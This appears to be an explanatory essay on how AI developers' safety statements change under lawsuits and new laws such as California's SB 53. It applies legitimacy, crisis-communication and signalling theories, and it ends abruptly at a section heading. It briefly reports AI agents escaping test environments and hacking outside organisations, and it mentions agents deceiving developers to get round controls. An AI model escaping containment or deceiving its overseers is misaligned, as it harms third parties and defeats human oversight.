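# How AI developers' safety language changes under liability and regulation

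## What safety language is and which pressures bear on it

Safety language is what an AI developer says about the dangers of its systems and its precautions against them. Developers address it to different audiences, and the same company may call its technology a danger to humanity in one document and deny responsibility for a particular harm in another. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed an open letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told a California court that ChatGPT had not caused the suicide of a sixteen-year-old user and that he had misused it.

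The two statements are logically compatible, because a technology could threaten humanity in the long run and still have played no part in a particular death. But an outsider can't infer much from either statement alone about what OpenAI will do next. It also isn't obvious whether the statements differ because OpenAI changed its mind, was addressing a different audience or was following a lawyer's advice.

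### Four components

Safety language has four components, and each can mislead in a different way. Claims about danger describe what a system could do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Many of these claims are forecasts, and a forecast of catastrophe can go decades without being proved false. Claims about precautions describe what the company does now, such as the tests it runs before a release. These claims are already true or false, but the company holds most of the evidence.

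Promises concern later conduct, so outsiders can sometimes check whether they were kept, depending largely on the conditions attached. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes a policy that Anthropic revised in early 2026, under which the company will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Only Anthropic can say what it believes about its lead, so a breach is hard to establish.

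The last component is a company's position on regulation. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls an example from 2023, when Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral and a former government minister, warned that heavy compliance costs under the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral". One can compare a position with what the company's lobbyists ask for in private, although it isn't true or false in the way a test result is.

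A simple count of safety words lumps the four together, so it may show no change when a company writes more about danger but promises less.

### Channels and their penalties

A channel is the kind of document or setting in which a company speaks. The table gives the main ones under American law.

| Channel | Main audience | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post, mission statement, interview | Customers, staff, journalists | Consumer-protection suits; state fines for some statements about catastrophic risk |
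| Testimony to Congress | Legislators | Up to five years in prison for a knowing lie about a material fact |
| Policy comment to a federal agency | Officials | Prosecution for a knowing lie; nothing for an opinion |
| Securities filing | Investors | Damages to shareholders, regulators' penalties, prison for wilful fraud |
| Court paper | Judge and opposing party | Sanctions from the judge; prosecution for perjury if sworn |
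| Safety framework or model report that a statute requires | Regulators, the public | Fines under the statute |

These penalties explain much of the difference between what a company says in court and what it tells investors. In a civil suit, a court generally treats an allegation as admitted if the defendant fails to deny it, so lawyers deny nearly everything. In securities filings, lawyers warn about nearly everything, because a company that warned investors about a danger in advance is harder to sue when the danger arrives. The same executive could approve both documents without changing their mind, so a difference between channels is weak evidence of insincerity. Changes within one channel over time are more informative, because the audience and the penalty stay roughly the same.

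### Kinds of legal exposure

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. The defect may be in the design or in the lack of an adequate warning, so a clear warning to users helps the company's defence. But if the company has published an essay about the product's dangers, the injured person's lawyers can put it before a jury to help show that the company knew about them.

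Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims to buyers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it. Under the usual test, a claim is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, and the FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Claims about precautions are the part of safety language most exposed to this law, because a buyer may rely on a statement like "we test every model for this."

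Securities law protects investors, and it centers on material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may often keep silent about a material fact if no rule requires it to speak. But it may not tell a half-truth, which is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it leaves out. In a 2024 decision, the US Supreme Court compared a child who does not mention having eaten a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert, which is a half-truth. The rule is stricter for a first sale of shares to the public, such as Anthropic's in November 2026. The company can owe damages for a material misstatement in its registration documents even if the error was innocent.

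Courts also disregard vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. "We are deeply committed to safety" usually gives a shareholder nothing to sue over, because no reasonable investor would treat it as a factual claim. A specific statement such as "We completed the following tests before release" can give grounds for a suit if it is false. Most of the legal risk therefore comes from statements that outsiders could check, which gives a cautious legal department reason to remove them.

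Reporting laws, by contrast, compel a company to speak, which counters some of the incentive to be vague. These laws have arrived quickly.

### The laws as of December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they decide that a model's capabilities are dangerous and what precautions follow. They must explain any material change to the framework within 30 days, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney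 general can sue for it.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, which makes voluntary promises legally enforceable. This may be the law's most consequential requirement. A framework must address certain subjects, including danger thresholds and the company's internal use of its models, but the statute doesn't set how strict the thresholds must be. A developer can lower its legal risk by improving its conduct or by promising less, and the statute alone is not enough to predict which it will choose.

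SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow range of incidents. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on that scale. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would probably count only if it had also deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. Researchers will see anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, but cannot compare a company's confidential account of an incident with its blog post.

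New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act closely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York text also bars private suits under the Act and lets developers argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. A company can therefore comply fully with the Act's disclosure rules and still deny responsibility in court.

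Illinois goes further, but on a later schedule. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the terms of SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting rule, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year begin only in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they operate. These audits could become the best evidence available for comparing developers' words with their conduct, depending on how much the developers redact.

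Another Illinois bill would tie safety language directly to liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection would not depend on the quality of the developer's precautions.

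The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and legal experts question how far it covers incidents during testing.

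In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Each of these steps is a pressure event, meaning a dated event that raises a company's legal or political exposure. Researchers can use the dates to compare what the company said before and after.

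### Pressure towards speed

Some of the pressure has pushed away from caution. Kraus traces this shift among democratic governments in 2025, when the G7's main statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A developer that talked less about danger in 2025 may have been adopting its government's language rather than trying to avoid a lawsuit.

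Competition pushes in the same direction. Anthropic's revised policy narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios reports that the change came during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had cut its use of Claude after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The timing is weak evidence that the dispute caused the revision, because the dispute concerned military uses, not delays, and rivalry with other laboratories could explain the revision by itself.

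Sources disagree about whether legal pressure makes AI developers talk more or less about danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that executives played up future catastrophe in 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, to draw politicians' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* expects regulation to reduce talk of danger, since a company that says nothing about catastrophic risk cannot mislead anyone about it. Kayser-Bril's argument rests on timing and motive, and earlier statements weaken it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was writing about superhuman AI as a threat to human existence in early 2015, before the company existed. Executives could still have sincerely believed in the danger and later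 used that belief tactically.

### Two questions, four combinations

Safety language can predict a developer's conduct, change under pressure, do both, or do neither. Critics often conclude that if the wording changed in response to a lawsuit, it must have been empty, but language that changes under pressure can still predict conduct.

| | Language tracks pressure | Language does not track pressure |
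|---|---|---|
| **Language predicts conduct** | A new law leads a company to publish stricter thresholds, and it then holds models back under them | A company gives every audience the same account for years and acts on it |
| **Language does not predict conduct** | A company adds promises after a lawsuit while its daily practice stays as it was | A company repeats the same safety paragraph every year, whatever it does |

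Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and called Anthropic the most striking case. Even if he is right about why Anthropic revised its policy, the new wording is a better guide to the company's conduct than the old promise, as long as it describes what the company now intends. If Anthropic had left the old promise on its website and ignored it, its language would have been more stable but less useful for predicting what it would do.

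A company can also fall into more than one cell. Its incident reports, which are subject to a deadline and a fine, might closely match its conduct, while its essays about extinction might reflect neither its conduct nor the law.

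## What theories of legitimacy, crisis response and signalling predict

Most of the theories relevant to safety language predate the AI industry and were developed with schools, oil companies and job applicants in mind. Sociologists asked why organisations adopt policies they don't follow. Communication researchers asked what a company should say after it has hurt someone, and economists asked when to believe a speaker who has something to gain. Nearly all of these theories predict that a company will change its wording after a lawsuit or a new bill, but they differ on whether it will change anything else.

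### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper within a society's norms. Regulators, lenders and recruits give a legitimate company the benefit of the doubt, but a company that loses legitimacy has to justify things its competitors do without being questioned. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) sorted a large, scattered literature into three forms of legitimacy, each with a different basis.

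Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A firm that saves money by using an AI model has a reason to support the model's developer. Moral legitimacy rests on people's judgement that the organisation does the right thing, whether or not they benefit. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity. People understand what the organisation is for and take its existence for granted, as they do with a post office.

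A company can lose one form of legitimacy and keep the others. If a chatbot plays a part in a death, its developer loses moral legitimacy. The product still works as well as before for other users, so a price cut would not restore moral legitimacy. A proposal to ban a class of AI systems threatens cognitive legitimacy because it reopens the question of whether such products should exist.

Suchman also examined how organisations gain, maintain and repair each form of legitimacy. This suggests that a company's wording will address the form that the pressure event damaged. After a death it would talk about care and values, and under threat of a ban it would compare its product to electricity or another technology that people once feared and now take for granted.

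Unless researchers match each response to the form of legitimacy under threat, the theory explains too much, since denial, apology and silence can all be called attempts to keep legitimacy. In a fair test, a researcher would decide which form an event threatened before reading the company's reply. The theory also predicts little about conduct, because legitimacy is a belief held by an audience that usually sees the company's wording but only sometimes its conduct.

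### Decoupling

Decoupling means adopting a policy in public without changing daily practice. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that societies develop shared ideas of what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Laws, professional training and the courts' definitions of negligence spread these ideas. An organisation that lacks an expected part looks careless, whatever its results. In one of their examples, a building's owner needs no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement".

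The parts an organisation is expected to have often interfere with its work or contradict one another. Enforcing them strictly would slow the organisation down, but if it dropped them it would lose legitimacy. Checking whether they work is also risky, because it would create a public record of any failure. So the organisation keeps the policy but doesn't require practice to follow it closely. It delegates work to professionals whom managers don't inspect, states its goals vaguely and stops collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan remarked that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Outsiders accept this because boards, accreditors and government agencies often find it easier to accept credentials than to inspect the work.

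The theory predicts decoupling, a gap between what an organization claims and what it does, mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Buyers can inspect a car and governments can order it off the road, but there is no comparable check on a school's graduates. An AI developer resembles both the carmaker and the school. Customers can find out within days whether a model writes good code, so the theory gives little reason to expect a gap between a developer's claims about usefulness and what it delivers. Almost nobody outside the company can measure whether it has lowered the chance of a rare catastrophe, so the theory predicts a gap between its claims and its actions on that risk.

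After a pressure event, a decoupling developer would be expected to add formal structures like its competitors', such as a safety committee, a new executive title or a published framework, without changing its practice. It would also be expected to resist inspection, which outsiders can observe more easily than the practice itself. Decoupling organisations avoid letting an independent evaluator check whether they comply with the frameworks they publish. Illinois will require such checks from 2028, when its yearly audits begin.

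The article argues for six propositions and proposes some studies, but it has no data of its own. It doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because staff in decoupled organisations may believe in the policy and work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

### Matching the response to the blame

A crisis response strategy is the stance an organisation takes after a harm. The organisation can deny the harm, play down its own part in it, or accept responsibility and repair the damage. In 2007 the communication scholar Timothy Coombs set out situational crisis communication theory, which advises managers on which stance will best protect their organisation's reputation. The theory builds on psychological research into blame. People look for the cause of a bad and unexpected event, and if they decide the organisation could have controlled it, they become angry, stop buying and complain to others.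 The right response therefore depends on how much blame people assign, which Coombs estimated from the type of event.

| Cluster | Typical events | Blame | Matched response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, workplace violence, false rumour | Very little | Information and concern for those affected; denial of the rumour |
| Accidental | Equipment failure, technical fault in a product, outsiders' claims that the company behaves improperly | Little | Diminish: stress the lack of intent or control; deny unfounded claims |
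| Preventable (also called intentional) | Accident or harmful product due to human error, knowing misconduct | A great deal | Rebuild: apologise and compensate |

People blame a company more for a crisis if it has had a similar one before or has a record of treating people badly. Either history can make an accident as damaging as a preventable crisis, so a company may excuse its first technical fault but should apologise for its third. Coombs didn't recommend apologising every time, because apology and compensation are expensive and, in an ordinary accident, protect a reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims. They can even convince people that the event was worse than they had thought. In every type of crisis, Coombs put the safety of those affected before the company's reputation.

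Harm from an AI system can fit more than one cluster. A chatbot's dangerous reply could be a technical fault, the result of a user tampering with the product, or the foreseeable result of releasing it too early. These explanations imply different amounts of blame for the company, so it can be expected to argue first for the one that implies the least, as OpenAI's lawyers did when they told the court that the sixteen-year-old had misused ChatGPT.

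*Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) lists in more detail how companies respond to accusations. An accuser claims that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. The company can contest its responsibility through denial, which includes blaming someone else, or through evasion of responsibility, which means pleading accident, good intentions, provocation or a lack of information. To reduce offensiveness, it can praise its own record, play down the damage, attack its accuser or pay compensation. It can also offer corrective action, which means promising to repair the damage or prevent a repeat, or mortification, which means confessing and asking for forgiveness.

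Corrective action matters most under legal pressure, because a company can take it without admitting fault. In Benoit's example, Tylenol's maker denied responsibility for the deaths of customers who had taken poisoned capsules, but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging. American evidence rules encourage denying fault while making changes, since a plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the defendant was at fault. A developer facing a lawsuit can therefore announce new safeguards with much less legal risk than apologising would carry. Someone who saw only the denial would underestimate how much the company had changed.

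Coombs and Benoit wrote mainly to give advice, so their work predicts what companies will say only if managers know that advice and are free to follow it. Managers with a lawsuit pending often aren't free to follow it.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested Coombs's theory more than most in its field. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and 2015. The more responsibility people assigned to an organisation, the worse they thought of it, with an average correlation of −0.54. The link between response strategy and reputation was much weaker, at 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that blame accounts for roughly 29% of the variation in reputation scores and the response for about 5%. Both associations varied with the crisis story that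 participants read.

The event therefore seems to matter far more than what the company says about it. *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs's reply, accepts that the theory has boundaries and treats the results as a way to find them. A manager can't undo the event, so even 5% may be worth having. But if the right words improve a company's reputation so little, it loses little by dropping them when its lawyers object.

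Lawyers care more about legal outcomes than about reputation. *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (Robbennolt, 2003) tested whether apologies help to settle claims. Robbennolt asked 145 university staff to imagine that an acquaintance on a bicycle had hit them, broken their arm and offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Depending on the version, the cyclist gave no apology, a partial apology ("I am so sorry that you were hurt") or a full one, which added that the accident was "all my fault". The injury and the offer were the same in every version.

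| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The full apology also improved people's opinion of the cyclist. The partial apology did no better than no apology on nearly every rating. Asked on a five-point scale whether the cyclist would be more careful in future, people gave an average of 4.18 after a full apology, 3.50 after none and 3.30 after a partial one.

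The settlement figures are tentative. They come from 63 people, roughly 21 for each version, because the other participants read versions that also described the law on apologies. The rise in acceptance relative to rejection after a full apology narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). In a second study of 361 people, Robbennolt varied the severity of the injury and the evidence of fault. The apology again affected opinion but had no significant effect on settlement. According to the Illinois News Bureau, a later Robbennolt study of more than 550 people found that apologies generally reduced the sums that injured people demanded.

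In the second study, people also thought a partial apology was better than none if the cyclist's fault was unclear. But if the injury was severe, they held a cyclist who gave a partial apology more responsible than one who gave no apology. An AI developer accused over a death is in the second situation, so a statement of sympathy that avoids the question of fault may be its worst option. It is also the statement most likely to result from a compromise between lawyers and communications staff.

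All this concerns acquaintances and a bicycle. Robbennolt warned that people might be more sceptical of legally protected apologies from a corporation.

### Why lawyers and communications staff disagree

Lawyers have long advised clients not to apologise, because a plaintiff can put an admission such as "it was our fault" before a jury. Benoit argued that a company at fault should probably admit it at once. He conceded that this may conflict with avoiding lawsuits, and that the company must then choose between the two.

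Some evidence supports the communications staff even on legal risk, which is the lawyers' concern. Robbennolt cites a survey in which 37% of patients and relatives who had taken legal action against doctors said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. A plaintiff's lawyer quoted in the same article described an accident in which a boy lay in hospital for 30 days before he died. The man responsible and his company wanted to tell the mother they were sorry, but said that their insurer had forbidden it. The lawyer was sure that she would never have sued if the man had spoken to her then.

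Some evidence also supports the lawyers. In a mock-jury experiment that Robbennolt describes, Brian Bornstein and colleagues varied whether a doctor accused of malpractice showed remorse. Participants awarded the most compensation when the doctor had shown remorse both just after the event and at the trial. Both groups of advisers could therefore be partly right, because an apology could reduce the number of claims but raise the cost of those that go to court.

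A company's size strengthens its lawyers' case against apologising. An apology to an acquaintance can settle a dispute, but a company with hundreds of millions of users faces claimants it has never heard of, and an admission in one case may help all of them, along with shareholders and state attorneys general, bring claims against it. Communications staff think about people who will never sue, such as customers, recruits and legislators. Nobody blames the general counsel for damage to those relationships, which builds up slowly.

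Several American states have tried to reduce the conflict by barring plaintiffs from using some apologies as evidence. Critics objected that a legally safe apology would be worthless to the person who received it. Robbennolt told some participants that the law protected the cyclist's apology and told others that it did not. Those told it was unprotected thought it less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to settle or their opinion of the cyclist.

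Crisis theory implies that developers should change their wording when the news breaks and the public blames them, whereas legal caution implies that they should change it when a claimant threatens or files a suit. The two dates are often the same, because the public learns of many harms from the lawsuit, so a researcher would need cases in which they are months apart to tell which explanation fits.

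### Cheap talk

Robbennolt's participants gave the cyclist credit for words that carried no legal risk. Economists assume that listeners are more skeptical. They call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker faces no penalty if it is false, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey when speaker and listener want different things.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public knows only that every value is equally likely. The public wants precaution equal to the danger, but the developer wants 0.1 less because precautions cost money. If the public believed exact figures, a developer whose model has a danger level of 0.6 would report 0.5. The public would learn to add something to every figure, the developer would subtract more, and soon the public could learn nothing from exact figures.

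A developer can still be believed if its message is vaguer. Suppose it reports risk only as "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The public then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. Below the line it prefers to say "low" and above it "high", so both words are believable, although they give the public little information. As the difference between the developer's and the public's interests grows, the "high" range shrinks, and once the difference reaches 0.25 no believable message is left.

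A developer may want more alarm than the facts justify, as Kayser-Bril suspects AI executives did in 2023. The same calculation then puts the cutoff for "high" at 0.3, and "high" becomes the word from which the public learns little.

A company can therefore be vague without any lawyer's involvement, because nobody would believe it if it were precise. Liability for harm and liability for false statements should also have different effects. Liability for harm makes the developer pay for accidents, which brings its interests closer to the public's and allows it to speak more precisely. Liability for false statements penalizes the developer for false claims without changing its interests.

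### When a penalty makes a claim believable

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive for a company without the claimed quality to copy. Michael Spence introduced the idea to economics in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can infer something about people's ability from their education if less able people find it harder to acquire. Similarly, a penalty for false statements can make a safety claim informative by making it more expensive for companies whose claim is untrue.

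Take a company that says it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. The claim earns the company *g* in sales and goodwill. If the claim is false, someone detects this with probability *p*, and the company then loses *L*. For a careless company the claim is always false, so it makes the claim only when

*g* > *pL*.

Suppose *g* is 10 and *L* is 100. If the chance of detection is 0.05, the expected loss is 5, which is less than *g*, so the careless company speaks. If the chance is 0.2, the expected loss is 20 and it stays silent.

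A careful company intends to test everything but fails in a share *e* of cases, perhaps because a team skips a test before a deadline or changes a model after testing. If the law punishes these failures like any other false claim, the careful company's expected loss is *epL*. In the table, *e* is 0.3.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Careless company's expected loss | Careful company's expected loss | Who makes the claim |
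|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 1.5 | Both |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 6 | Only the careful company |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 12 | Neither |

The claim is informative to a listener only in the middle row. When detection is rare, both companies make the claim. When the penalty doubles to 200, the careful company also stops making it, and the public loses a true signal. At a detection rate of 0.2, the claim separates the two companies only if the penalty is between 50 and about 167. Better detection can have the same effect as a heavier penalty, because only the product of the two matters. If auditors raised the detection rate to 0.4 and the penalty stayed at 100, the careful company would again expect to lose 12 and would not make the claim.

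Companies can also make a vague claim instead of going silent. Suppose that a vague claim, such as a "deep commitment to safety", earns 5 and carries no penalty because courts treat it as puffery. At a penalty of 100, the careful company nets 4 from the specific claim, so it prefers the vague one. It switches once the penalty passes about 83, well below the level that would otherwise have silenced it.

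Measures of safety language can be hard to interpret. One such measure is specificity, the share of safety statements that name an action, threshold, date or party an outsider could check. If specificity falls after a new law, a careless company may have stopped lying, or a careful one may be avoiding lawsuits over honest mistakes. The wording would look the same in both cases, and only evidence about conduct could distinguish them.

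Harsher liability could lead the careful company to test more reliably rather than stop making the claim. If it cut its failure rate from 0.3 to 0.1, its expected loss at a penalty of 200 would fall from 12 to 4, and it could make the claim again at a profit of 6. It would therefore be willing to spend up to 6 on better testing.

The law can also penalize honest failures less than lies. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If such a rule cut the careful company's penalty from 200 to 50, its expected loss would be 3, while the careless company's would stay at 40.

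Reporting duties work differently because they penalise silence. If false claims carry a penalty of 200 and silence a fine of 15, the careful company speaks, because it would lose 2 on balance by speaking and 15 by staying silent. The careless company would lose 30 by speaking, so it pays the fine. The two companies behave differently only if the law requires a specific statement. If a vague statement is enough, both will file one.

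The model simplifies a good deal by treating the value of the claim as fixed, although sensible listeners should discount a claim that careless companies also make. If real listeners are as forgiving as Robbennolt's participants, they will discount the claim only slightly, and careless companies will have more reason to make it.

Acts can also be signals, but being expensive isn't enough to make them so. A three-month delay to a release may cost a careful developer as much revenue as a careless one. Outsiders can infer care from the delay only if the careful developer gains something from it that the careless one would not, such as avoiding an accident it expects to pay for. Letting outsiders inspect the testing records is a better signal, because a careless developer could lose its reputation, whereas a careful one would use some staff time. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was expensive,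 but it is evidence of the company's views on weapons and surveillance, and little evidence of the quality of its tests.

### The case for promising too much

In a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility, the organisation scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that a gap between a company's words and conduct can be useful, whereas the theories so far treat it as a fault. They used the term "aspirational talk" for public statements of intentions that a company has not yet met. They thought such talk could start to change the company even if the people who wrote it had no detailed plan for carrying it out.

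An AI company's public promise to delay dangerous models can influence people inside and outside the company even if the chief executive didn't mean it. Once the promise is published, an engineer who wants a delay can cite company policy rather than just a personal opinion, and a manager who disagrees has to explain why the policy doesn't apply. Some employees will have joined because of the promise and may leave if the company drops it. Journalists and campaigners will quote it, and competitors will have to say why they have nothing similar.

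Meyer and Rowan partly support the argument, although readers mostly remember them for the opposite view. They wrote that displays of confidence are "not simply vacuous", because the people who take part also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They also allowed that an organisation with such ceremonies might be more effective in the long run, because the ceremonies bind people to act in good faith.

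In 2013, Christensen and his co-authors argued for letting companies state aspirations they have not yet met. They warned that companies allowed to say only what they already do would aim low. AI law has since strengthened their case, because under SB 53 an intention that a large developer puts in its safety framework can become a duty. The signalling model leads to the same worry about low aims, because a critic who counts every unmet promise as hypocrisy will give the best score to a company that promises nothing.

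Still, the argument for aspirational talk depends on someone with leverage over the company remembering the promise, and companies can rewrite promises, as Anthropic did with its policy on delays. The old promise exposed Anthropic to criticism that a company with no such policy would have escaped, but the criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore it.

The idea is also hard to test. The 2013 article is a conceptual argument and sets no deadline by which practice should catch up, so a defender can describe any broken promise as one the company hasn't kept yet. A researcher would have to fix a period in advance, perhaps two years, and check whether the gap narrowed within it.

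### Telling the theories apart

Wording alone will rarely distinguish between these theories. Decoupling and aspirational talk both predict impressive new policies after a scandal, and legal caution and cheap talk both predict vagueness. The theories differ more on what the company does next and whether it lets anyone check what it does. None predicts how large a shift will be. The table gives each theory's prediction for the period after a pressure event.

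| Theory | Wording | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Addresses the form of legitimacy that the event damaged | Changes that the audience can see; no clear prediction for the rest |
| Decoupling | New policies, titles and committees that resemble competitors' | Practice stays as it was, and the company resists inspection |
| Situational crisis communication | Excuses when the public assigns little blame, apologies when it assigns a great deal | Compensation and other aid to victims when blame is high |
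| Legal caution | Sympathy without admission of fault, from the date of the legal threat | Repairs may go ahead, but the company does not present them as an admission |
| Cheap talk | Vaguer if the event pulls the company's interests away from the public's, more exact if it brings them together | Follows the company's costs, whatever it says |
| Penalties for false claims | Careless companies drop specific claims first; under heavier penalties, careful ones turn vague or silent too | Careful companies may improve their practice so that they can keep making the claim |
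| Aspirational talk | Promises that go beyond current practice | Practice moves towards the promise over the following years |

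## Studies of developers' blog posts and mission statements

Safety language is easiest to collect from developers' own websites, because the posts are public and most are dated. Vague claims also carry the least risk for a company there, so much of the wording is likely to be general. Researchers have so far described that wording better than they have explained why it changes.

### A close reading of 75 documents

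De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely to see whom the wording presents as authoritative and what it leaves out. They chose the three companies using chatbot market-share figures, and excluded Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers and Perplexity because its product is mainly a search engine.

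The researchers used Google to search each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. The final set of documents, complete by July 2025, contained 38 news-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

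De read a random subset and drafted labels for what each passage was about, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations". De and Lima then separately labelled five more documents per company, compared their results and revised the list. They repeated this exercise before De labelled all 75 documents. Other labels covered how the companies wrote, including their metaphors. The paper gives no score for how often the two coders agreed.

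The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and assigned it to many parties. OpenAI called for policymakers and AI providers to work together, Anthropic urged governments to act promptly, and Google's prohibited-use policy gave users some of the responsibility. De and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability, by which they mean having to explain and answer for harm that has already happened. The companies were vague about accountability in these documents and did not specify who would face consequences when a product hurt someone.

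The finding is convincing as a description, but we can learn little from it about AI companies in particular. A blog post that named the party at fault for future injuries would help a plaintiff's lawyer, so one would expect a ladder manufacturer to avoid naming one too. The search terms also guaranteed that responsibility would come up often.

The documents also covered internal governance at length. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Sam Altman, and listed the former security officials it would consult. Anthropic described a Responsible Scaling Team and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its mission. De and colleagues argue that such announcements present the companies as the natural guardians of AI safety. Meyer and Rowan would have predicted these structures, but would also have asked whether they changed anything.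 The study could not answer that because it used no internal documents, which might show, for example, whether the committee had ever delayed a release.

The companies were selective about the regulation they supported. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about liability for AI and to change the law only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed. It also called self-regulation and co-regulation the most effective approach in the vast majority of cases, though it acknowledged that leaving some contentious uses to companies alone would be undemocratic.

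De and colleagues treat these statements as parts of one industry position, although they were published years apart. Google published its advice on liability in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic called for surgical rules in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Only Anthropic's statement could be a response to the recent wave of AI legislation. Pooling documents from different years hides the changes that would show whether legal pressure mattered. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and cannot be generalised, and they call for studies that follow the language over time.

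OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology. De and colleagues see these statements as leaving room for failure, but a plaintiff could also quote them against the company.

### Ten years of word counts

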